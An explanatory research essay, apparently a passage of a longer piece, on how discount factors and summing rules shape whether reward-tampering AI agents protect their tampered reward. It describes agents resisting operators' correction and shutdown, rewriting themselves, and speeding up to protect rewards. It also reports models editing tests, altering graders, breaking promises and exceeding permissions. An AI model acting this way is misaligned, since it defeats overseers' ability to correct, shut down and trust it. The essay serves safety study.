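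The realistic agent objects to a new γ only if its new self would act differently. If the only available protection took 100 steps to build, an agent with γ = 0.999 would build it. A realistic agent with γ = 0.99 values that project at 13.4 and leaving the system alone at 50.3, so it would refuse a change to 0.999. It would also resist operators who tried to correct a γ they had set badly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues list resistance to correction as a drawback of realistic agents.

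An agent that is realistic in this sense can still tamper with its rewards. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that their theorem covers changes to the utility function, and that the chess player might still alter the chessboard program to send it high rewards. An agent that counts the rewards it will actually receive and weighs them by its present rule can therefore take control of its reward signal and still refuse any change to γ.

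They also warn that a hedonistic agent could end up caring only about surviving to enjoy its altered utility, though in milder cases it might not care whether anyone shut it down. They don't say what determines which of these happens. It depends partly on whether the agent's new function also assigns a value of 1 to the steps after a shutdown. If it does, the agent has no reason to prevent one.

### Raising the cap and delaying the end

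A realistic agent with a full cap is indifferent to raising the cap to a million, because its current summing rule gives every future the same value. If it did raise the cap, it would then accept up to 916 steps of protection work.

*Model-based Utility Functions* proves that a discounting agent won't change its utility function or its discounting, but assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues drop this assumption and prove that every later version of a realistic agent does as well as the original, judged by the original utility function. If the agent's total reward is capped and has already reached the cap, their guarantee rules nothing out, because everything the agent could turn into does equally well. Designers who wanted a capped agent to stay satisfied would therefore need to build in the rule that it changes itself only for a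 strict improvement.

If an agent's objective is to collect reward up to step 100, it gains nothing, judged by that objective, from changing the 100 in its code to 1,000. It does gain from delaying an end signal, as the agent did in Farquhar and colleagues' camera game, because the delay brings more reward under the same summing rule.

### When an agent disagrees with its later self

Some agents have a reason to change their summing rule even when judging by their current one. They are time-inconsistent, meaning they make a plan and later prefer a different one even if nothing unexpected has happened.

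With a constant γ, this can't happen. A reward eleven steps away counts γ times as much as one ten steps away. Five steps later, the rewards are six and five steps away, and the ratio is still γ. Under a rolling horizon, the ratio changes, because a reward just beyond the horizon counts for nothing until the agent moves forward a step, and then it counts in full.

In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. An agent that always counts only rewards in the next two steps prefers to wait one step for 2/3, but after that step it prefers to wait one more for 3/4, so it waits forever and receives nothing. An agent that discounts with γ = 0.99 collects the reward after eight or nine steps, which it values equally.

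An agent that knows it is time-inconsistent can treat its future selves as other players in a game and choose its best response to what they will do. In this example, the game has two stable solutions: the agent would collect at any odd-numbered step, or at any even-numbered step. The agent at the first step does better under the even-numbered solution, because it can wait one step and receive 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter note that such games can have several solutions with different returns, which they see as another reason to avoid time-inconsistent rules.

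The agent could instead rewrite its rule to make its later selves act on its current preferences. Suppose a tampering agent always counts reward over the next 100 steps, and a repair after step 150 will end its reward. Nothing else threatens the reward, and the agent can prevent the repair only by working without reward from step 81 to step 100. At step 81, it counts rewards up to step 180, so it expects a total of 80 if it does the work and 70 if it doesn't. At step 1, it counts rewards only up to step 100, so the work would reduce its total from 100 to 80. It would therefore give up one step's reward at the start to replace its rolling horizon with a fixed end at step 100, so that its later self would let the repair go ahead.

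Rewriting the rule can also make an agent more protective. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. *a hypothesis concerning discounting*, a forum post, suggests that a hyperbolic discounter that could modify itself perfectly would fix its curve to one date, and would then discount less and less steeply for the rest of its life. For example, if the weight is 1/(1 + 0.01 × delay), each step of delay at the start reduces a reward's weight by about 1 per cent, as with γ = 0.99. If the agent fixes this curve to its first step, the reduction after 900 steps is only about 0.1 per cent per step, as with γ = 0.999. If it doesn't, its discounting starts again from the steep part of the curve at every step.

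*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) tested whether consistency helps agents that learn to play Atari games. A time-consistent agent scored higher in 33 of 50 games than an agent that was also told the time but kept its inconsistent weights. The consistent agent also beat one with ordinary discounting in 40 of the 50, but that agent wasn't told the time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

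### Agents that foresee a change and agents that ignore it

An agent can become time-inconsistent because someone else changes its objective. Everitt and colleagues discuss agents that evaluate the future with their current reward function. In the rocks-and-diamonds game they used to illustrate reward function tampering, such an agent may push rocks into the goal area for a while, then remove them to make room for diamonds after users update its reward function.

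Everitt and colleagues describe two designs for such agents. The TI-considering agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) plans for its later self to follow the updated function. In the game, where the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, this agent gathers rocks and avoids the user, who would correct the function. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would go on choosing every action by its current function, so it has no incentive to avoid the user or to step on the parameter tiles. The user corrects its function, and it then gathers diamonds.

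The same difference would affect operators who wanted to make a tampering agent less patient. Suppose they plan to lower its γ from 0.99 to 0.9 before it starts a ten-step protection project. A TI-considering agent expects to lose 31.5 from the change, so it has a reason to stop them. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason, and after the change it would no longer give up even one step's reward to remove the standard hazard. Operators might then find it easier to repair the reward program, but the agent could still resist because the repair would reduce the rewards it expects.

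These results depend on assumptions that may not hold, including that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues note that if others can read an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. By the same reasoning, if operators shut down patient agents but left short-sighted ones running, a patient agent might lower its own γ to avoid being shut down.

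Whether a real system is closer to the TI-ignoring or the TI-considering design may depend on its learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues report analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values an action by assuming the agent will make the best possible choices afterwards, may be naturally TI-ignoring. Some versions of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent actually does next, may be TI-considering.

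### Speed as protection

An agent that refuses any change to its summing rule may still want to run faster. Everitt, Filan and colleagues give changes that save computation time without altering behaviour as an example of beneficial self-modification. For a tampering agent, though, running faster can have an effect similar to protection.

Suppose that each step lasts one second, the tampered system has a 1 per cent chance of failing each second, and the agent discounts by γ = 0.99 per step. If it runs ten times faster and still receives 1 per step, its hazard per step becomes

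1 − 0.99^(1/10) ≈ 0.001

and the value of its unprotected system rises from 50.3 to

1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 91

If the agent becomes ten times faster, the system still lasts 100 seconds on average, but that is about 1,000 steps instead of 100. The agent would go without reward for up to 29 of its original steps to gain this speed, nearly as many as the 34 it would go without to remove the hazard completely.

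| Summing rule | Expected return at 1 step per second | Expected return at 10 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 |
| Long-run average | 0 | 0 |
| Episode of 100 steps | 63.4 | 95.2 |
| Capped sum, B = 50 | 39.5 | 48.8 |

The averaging agent gains nothing because the system is still certain to fail eventually, but the other agents can collect most of the reward they care about before it fails. If the episode lasted 100 seconds instead of 100 steps, the return would rise about tenfold, from 63.4 to 631, because the agent would also collect ten times as many rewards.

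A faster agent is less willing to spend time on slow, physical protection. At the original speed, it would accept a project lasting up to 34 seconds. At ten steps per second, it would accept only 8 steps, or 0.8 seconds, so it would refuse to spend even a few seconds reinforcing a door. Operators would also have less time to respond, measured in the agent's steps. If the agent could speed up without limit, its return would approach 100, the value of a perfectly protected system, even though the actual system would be no safer.

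Running faster helps only if the hazard depends on physical time and the summing rule counts steps. If the failures came from the computation itself, such as wear on a disk that the agent used at every step, the hazard per step would stay at 1 per cent. If designers fixed both the discounting and the reward per second, running ten times faster would leave the value almost unchanged, at 49.8. An agent that could increase its reward per step again would get round the limit on reward per second, but not the discounting per second.

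### Small mistakes that grow

The proof that realistic agents keep their objectives assumes they always choose the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents whose choices can fall short of the best possible discounted return by up to a small amount ε. Such an agent may rewrite itself into one that performs badly later, because the later loss is small once discounted.

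A loss of δ at step t is worth only γ^(t−1) × δ at the first step. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε now can therefore accept a modification that will cost it, on average,

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

by step t. The second term is the ceiling on the discounted return. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss reaches this maximum after 66 steps. With γ = 0.99, it takes 917 steps. A more impatient agent can thus deteriorate sooner. Tětek and colleagues stress that this is the worst case and that many agents would do better.

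An agent that optimises perfectly loses some value if its utility function or model of the world is slightly wrong, or if its discount factor is too low. Self-modification doesn't make that loss grow, because the agent keeps acting on its nearly correct knowledge and has no reason to make that knowledge worse.

In a tampering agent, the deterioration could damage the protection of its reward or the rule that makes it want that protection. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent might accept a modification that made its later self abandon all its defences after step 67, which is less than seven seconds at ten steps per second. But the bound limits only how much reward the agent might lose, so operators couldn't count on the modified agent being easier to switch off.

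## Do trained AI systems take on the summing rule they were trained with?

Trained AI systems don't necessarily take on the summing rule that developers used to train them. The calculations so far concern ideal agents, which compare plans by their return. A language model's training algorithm instead uses the return to adjust a neural network. The trained network may pursue that return, reward over a longer or shorter period, or something else that accompanied reward in training.

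Several summing rules can also fit the same training equally well. If every training episode offers a choice between a reward of 1 and no reward, agents with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.999 both learn to take the 1. But in the standard example, the first agent would give up no reward for protection, while the second would work for up to 216 steps to get it. Reward functions that favour shutdown and ones that oppose it can also fit the same training equally well, as in the argument by Krakovna and Kramar that Thorstad criticises.

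### Is reward what a trained system wants?

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reinforcement learning won't generally produce systems that care mainly about reward. In one example, a person trains an AI to put away rubbish by pressing a reward button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The AI may later work out what the button does, but training has never strengthened a desire to press it. The AI may even avoid pressing it, because doing so could make it care about the button and put away less rubbish.

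Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as it favours getting reward. Turner also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly pursue it.

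Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the policy with the highest return, but their conditions don't hold in the real world. Turner notes that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. AIXI maximises reward by definition, but Turner doesn't think real training produces anything close to AIXI.

An AI that didn't care about reward might still protect the reward button. Turner credits Quintin Pope with observing that such an AI would probably want to control the button to prevent unwanted changes to its values. It would guard the button to keep people from pressing it, whereas a tampering agent guards its reward system to keep the reward coming. A summing rule for reward therefore wouldn't predict how hard such an AI would work to protect the button.

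Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust how likely a system is to take each action, and says he hadn't analysed language models that are first trained on text. These models may already know about reward and grading when reinforcement learning begins, so it could strengthen their reasoning about both from the start. Turner also accepts that training on a wide range of tasks could favour reward-seeking, since wanting reward helps with every task, unlike a narrower goal such as putting away rubbish.

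Mallen and Shlegeris explain in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) why high reward in training doesn't show what motivates a system. A system that aims for reward can do as well in training as one that aims for paperclips in the distant future and behaves well so that developers will deploy it. So can a system with a mixture of narrower motives, each suited to particular tasks. Which of these develops depends partly on what the model learned from text and how simply the network can represent each motive. These systems could perform equally well in training but plan over very different periods afterwards.

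### One reward at the end

Developers usually train language models in finite episodes, often with a single reward at the end. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a small example in which an automatic checker scores the finished answer. The model receives six digits and a table that maps each digit to a pair of digits. It has to write out the replacements and then give the twelve-digit result. The checker is deliberately imperfect. It gives a reward of 1 if the answer has the right format and its last two digits are correct. It doesn't check the other ten digits or the working.

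Suppose an episode has T actions and ends with a reward of R. All the earlier rewards are 0, so the undiscounted return at any action t is

0 + 0 + … + R = R

Every action therefore has the same return, however early it comes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first of 1,000 actions would have a return of about 0.00004R.

A single final reward can make an agent more protective during the episode, because it gives up no reward while it works on protection. Suppose an agent in a 100-step episode gets a reward of 1 at the last step if its tampered system still works. Without protection, the system has a 1 per cent risk of failure per step, so the chance of getting the reward is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37 per cent. If the agent first spends k steps on protection, the chance is 0.99ᵏ, so protection is worthwhile even if it takes 98 steps. With a reward at every step, it would be worthwhile only if it took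 at most 21.

Arguments that an AI would seek permanent control often assume an endless sum, as Bengio and colleagues do. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a discounted version. Its agent earns r at each step and has a probability p of being shut down. It can instead spend one step on a confrontation that costs C and removes the threat for good. It prefers to confront people if

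γr/(1 − γ) − C > r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With r = 1, p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent confronts people whenever C is below about 48.7. An agent with only ten steps left wouldn't confront them even if C were 0, because it would lose a step's reward.

These endless sums would better describe training on tasks with no natural end, for which Naik and colleagues recommend average reward. They don't describe the training of a language model that gets one reward for a finished answer.

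### Where does an episode end?

Training may encourage a model to plan beyond what developers call an episode. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes two concepts of an episode. The "intuitive episode" is a natural unit that developers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training directly penalises a model for failing to plan ahead. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period can't exceed six months, because nothing that happens later can affect the training.

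Carlsmith tests whether the incentivized episode differs from the one developers define. The agent in the test can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. If training teaches the agent to give up its 1, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

In experiments that Krueger and colleagues published in 2020, simple policy-gradient agents learned to take a reward of 1 each day rather than give it up for 10 the next day. But some agents trained with Q-learning gave up the 1 almost 90 per cent of the time, even though their algorithm ignored reward on later days. Carlsmith attributes this to Q-learning tracking the average reward that followed each action. An agent that usually gave up the 1 also usually started the day with 10 from the day before. The algorithm credited that 10 to the agent's choice on the day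 it arrived, which could reinforce the habit of giving up the 1.

Other parts of training can reward planning beyond the intuitive episode. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, but training encourages them to compute things that help with later tokens as well as the next one. A single token is therefore too short to be the incentivized episode. Carlsmith also imagines developers who train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the agent that does best in the last game. This selection favours agents that sacrifice earlier games to improve their chances in the last one.

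A model can also learn a goal that extends beyond the incentivized episode. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes. It might learn to maximize the number of coins it gets over all time, if this led to equally good behaviour during the ten minutes. Developers might even encourage longer-term goals by rewarding actions they expect to increase a company's profits years later. An immediate reward can then depend on predictions about the distant future, as with the approval in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

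### Reward on the episode and return on the action

A model that pursues reward could add it up in more than one way. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Alex Mallen distinguishes two possibilities. A reward-on-the-episode seeker pursues a high reward for the whole episode. A return-on-the-action seeker pursues only the return that reinforces its current action, the discounted sum of rewards from that action onward.

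If the only reward comes at the end and the algorithm doesn't discount it, this return equals the reward for the episode. The two kinds of system then behave identically, so training can't distinguish them.

A system that seeks the return on each action can behave differently from one that seeks the largest total for the episode if developers reward actions separately, as in MONA, which adds an overseer's approval to each action's immediate reward. Suppose one action earns 2 units of approval now and another increases a later reward by 3. The return on an action excludes later rewards, so a return-on-the-action seeker chooses the first, while a system that wants the largest episode total chooses the second. Mallen thinks return-on-the-action seekers might be less likely to take over, because a single action would almost never be enough to do so. He considers them somewhat less plausible if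 an action is a single token, because of the computation involved.

Training might also produce something like a capped sum even if developers never cap the return itself. Some algorithms limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20 per cent. Once the probability has risen by this much, a higher return doesn't raise it further. Mallen suggests that a system trained this way might care about return only up to a point.

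A reward-on-the-episode seeker's belief about the length of its episode determines whether lasting control is worth pursuing. In Mallen's example, an AI that receives its reward after building a single training environment would probably have too little time to disempower people before the reward arrived. If it regarded its whole deployment as one episode, it might have enough time, and control over its reward could remain useful throughout.

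An episode in this sense is a set of actions that share a reward, so it may not match a conversation or a task. If a model gets a separate reward for checking its own work, the checking is a new episode. Work from many conversations could also share one reward and form a much longer episode.

It is less clear what a reward-seeker would do after training, when there may be no reward. Mallen thinks it could act as if it were still in training. In that case, its training episodes might continue to determine how far ahead it planned.

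Developers might be able to shorten the episode by giving such a system smaller tasks. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* contrasts telling one system to advance the frontier of AI capabilities with giving separate systems narrow research tasks and small budgets. The separate systems would have less reason to seek lasting control but would collaborate less well. Short-term aims also may not last, because a system with a long-term goal has a reason to spread it to other copies, while one that wants only its current reward has little reason to preserve its aims.

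### Would a reward-seeker care about later episodes?

A reward-seeker might also count the reward of other copies of itself, or of later models that share its weights (the numbers that determine how the network behaves). If the same tampered system supplied all that reward, the reward-seeker would accept much longer projects to protect it, as would the agent that counts later episodes in full.

A later forum analysis tentatively estimates which kind of reward-seeker developers are likely to produce in the near future. It gives a 55 per cent chance that such a system would seek reward only within its episode and a 45 per cent chance that it would have a wider scope. The 45 per cent consists of 20 points for systems that would act on their wider aims during training and 25 for systems that would hold back to stop training from changing those aims. These figures are one person's judgement and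 apply only to systems that seek reward.

The main argument for a wider scope is that models learn from text that often treats all copies of an AI as one individual with one name. Training that gives a model a consistent character could strengthen this idea. If one training episode can't affect another, caring about later episodes doesn't lower a model's reward, so training would do little to remove it.

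The author still thinks the narrower scope is more likely, partly because future training will probably let episodes interact. For example, several copies of a model might work on the same program, each rewarded for its own part. A copy that neglected its part to help the others would get less reward, so training would discourage this. The author also expects a model's idea of what counts as itself to be easy to change, and doesn't expect near-future models to be good at protecting their aims from training. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which the author takes as a sign that it partly identifies with one conversation.

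*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's research blog, also quotes a model that reasons about how to get the highest final reward and adds that "we only care about grade for this conversation". A model that seeks reward only within the current episode would think this way, but one remark doesn't establish what controls the model's behaviour.

### What have trained models done to their graders?

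The clearest evidence that language models act on beliefs about reward comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents about what different people and programs preferred. In one set, the grader (the program that scores the model's work) preferred one behaviour and OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite; the other set reversed these preferences. A model that acts to get a high grade should follow the grader's preference in both cases. The documents never described how an AI responded to these preferences, so the models had no example to copy.

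Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its work. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 per cent of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar change between the early and late versions.

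Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to write code by rewarding them for passing automatic tests. These models had learned to edit the test files, which is a form of tampering because the files determined the reward. The researchers measured how much more often each model used a particular coding style when it believed the grader preferred that style. For gpt-oss-120b, the average difference rose from 33 percentage points before the reward-hacking training to 86 afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

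These experiments mostly used short programming tasks, and the o3 results come from a single training run. They show that a model's beliefs about a grader can change its behavior, but they don't show the period over which it sums reward, because a model that seeks a good grade on one task could break the promise as often as one that seeks reward over years. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish models that seek reward for its own sake from models that seek it as a means to something else.

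In experiments from 2024, language models occasionally rewrote their own reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reports that neither further training against gaming nor training the models to be harmless eliminated this behaviour. The training tasks were artificial, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training would lead to tampering.

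More recent models have interfered with graders during tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases in which the model altered a scoring system to always return perfect scores. These cases show that the model could do this, but not how often it would.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Højmark and colleagues describe one method, in which the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR also estimated the length of task that the model could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating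 counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

Some of this cheating exploited the grader without taking control of it, so it was not tampering. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), for example, a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the grading criteria even when they lacked a required explanation, and the program that judged them could still give them high scores. The model could influence its score through these claims, but it had no control over the program's code or the recorded score.

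Newer models may cheat less. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Small agents can learn to tamper much more consistently. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, agents received a bounded reward for keeping a simulated need satisfied, and all 80 agents across four versions of the task learned to tamper. When tampering was possible, only 1 of 20 agents solved the task in one version, and none of 20 did in another. When it wasn't possible, all 20 solved the task in both versions. A related study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), lets agents reset the simulated need directly and classifies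 the reset as input tampering.

The best possible policy can tamper much less than this. For three sets of conditions, *Satisfied, Not Solving* calculated a policy that tampered once or twice and then reached the goal within 13 steps. If the same was true in the versions where the agents failed, those agents hadn't learned to maximise the return they were trained on. The behaviour of an ideal agent with the same summing rule would then be a poor guide to theirs, even though they had learned to tamper.

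### Has anyone changed the summing rule and measured protection?

No published experiment appears to have trained otherwise identical systems with different summing rules and then measured how strongly they protected a tampered reward. Farquhar and colleagues came close by changing the horizon in their camera game. They measured whether agents tampered, but did not measure what the agents would give up to keep the tampering in place.

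Experiments on shutdown measure protective behaviour more directly, but they don't vary the summing rule. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes work by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. A model whose only goal was to finish the current task could behave this way, and so could one whose goal was to keep running indefinitely. To tell them apart, researchers would need to see what the models did once the task was complete and their reward was final.

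The standard example suggests a more direct test. Researchers could train agents with discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, then give each a tampered reward system with a hazard of 1 per cent and offer it protection projects of different lengths. If the agents had taken on their training rules, the longest projects they accepted would be close to 0, 34 and 216 steps. The agents would first need to learn how the hazard and the protection worked, but if researchers trained them on the same choice used in the test, they might simply memorise the answer.

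With language models, researchers could instead change how long a model believed its episode was, using invented documents like those of Højmark and colleagues. Some copies would come to believe that their reward became final after each answer, and others that it depended on a year of work. If the model cared about reward on the episode, the copies that believed in the longer episode should do more to protect a tampered grader after giving an answer.
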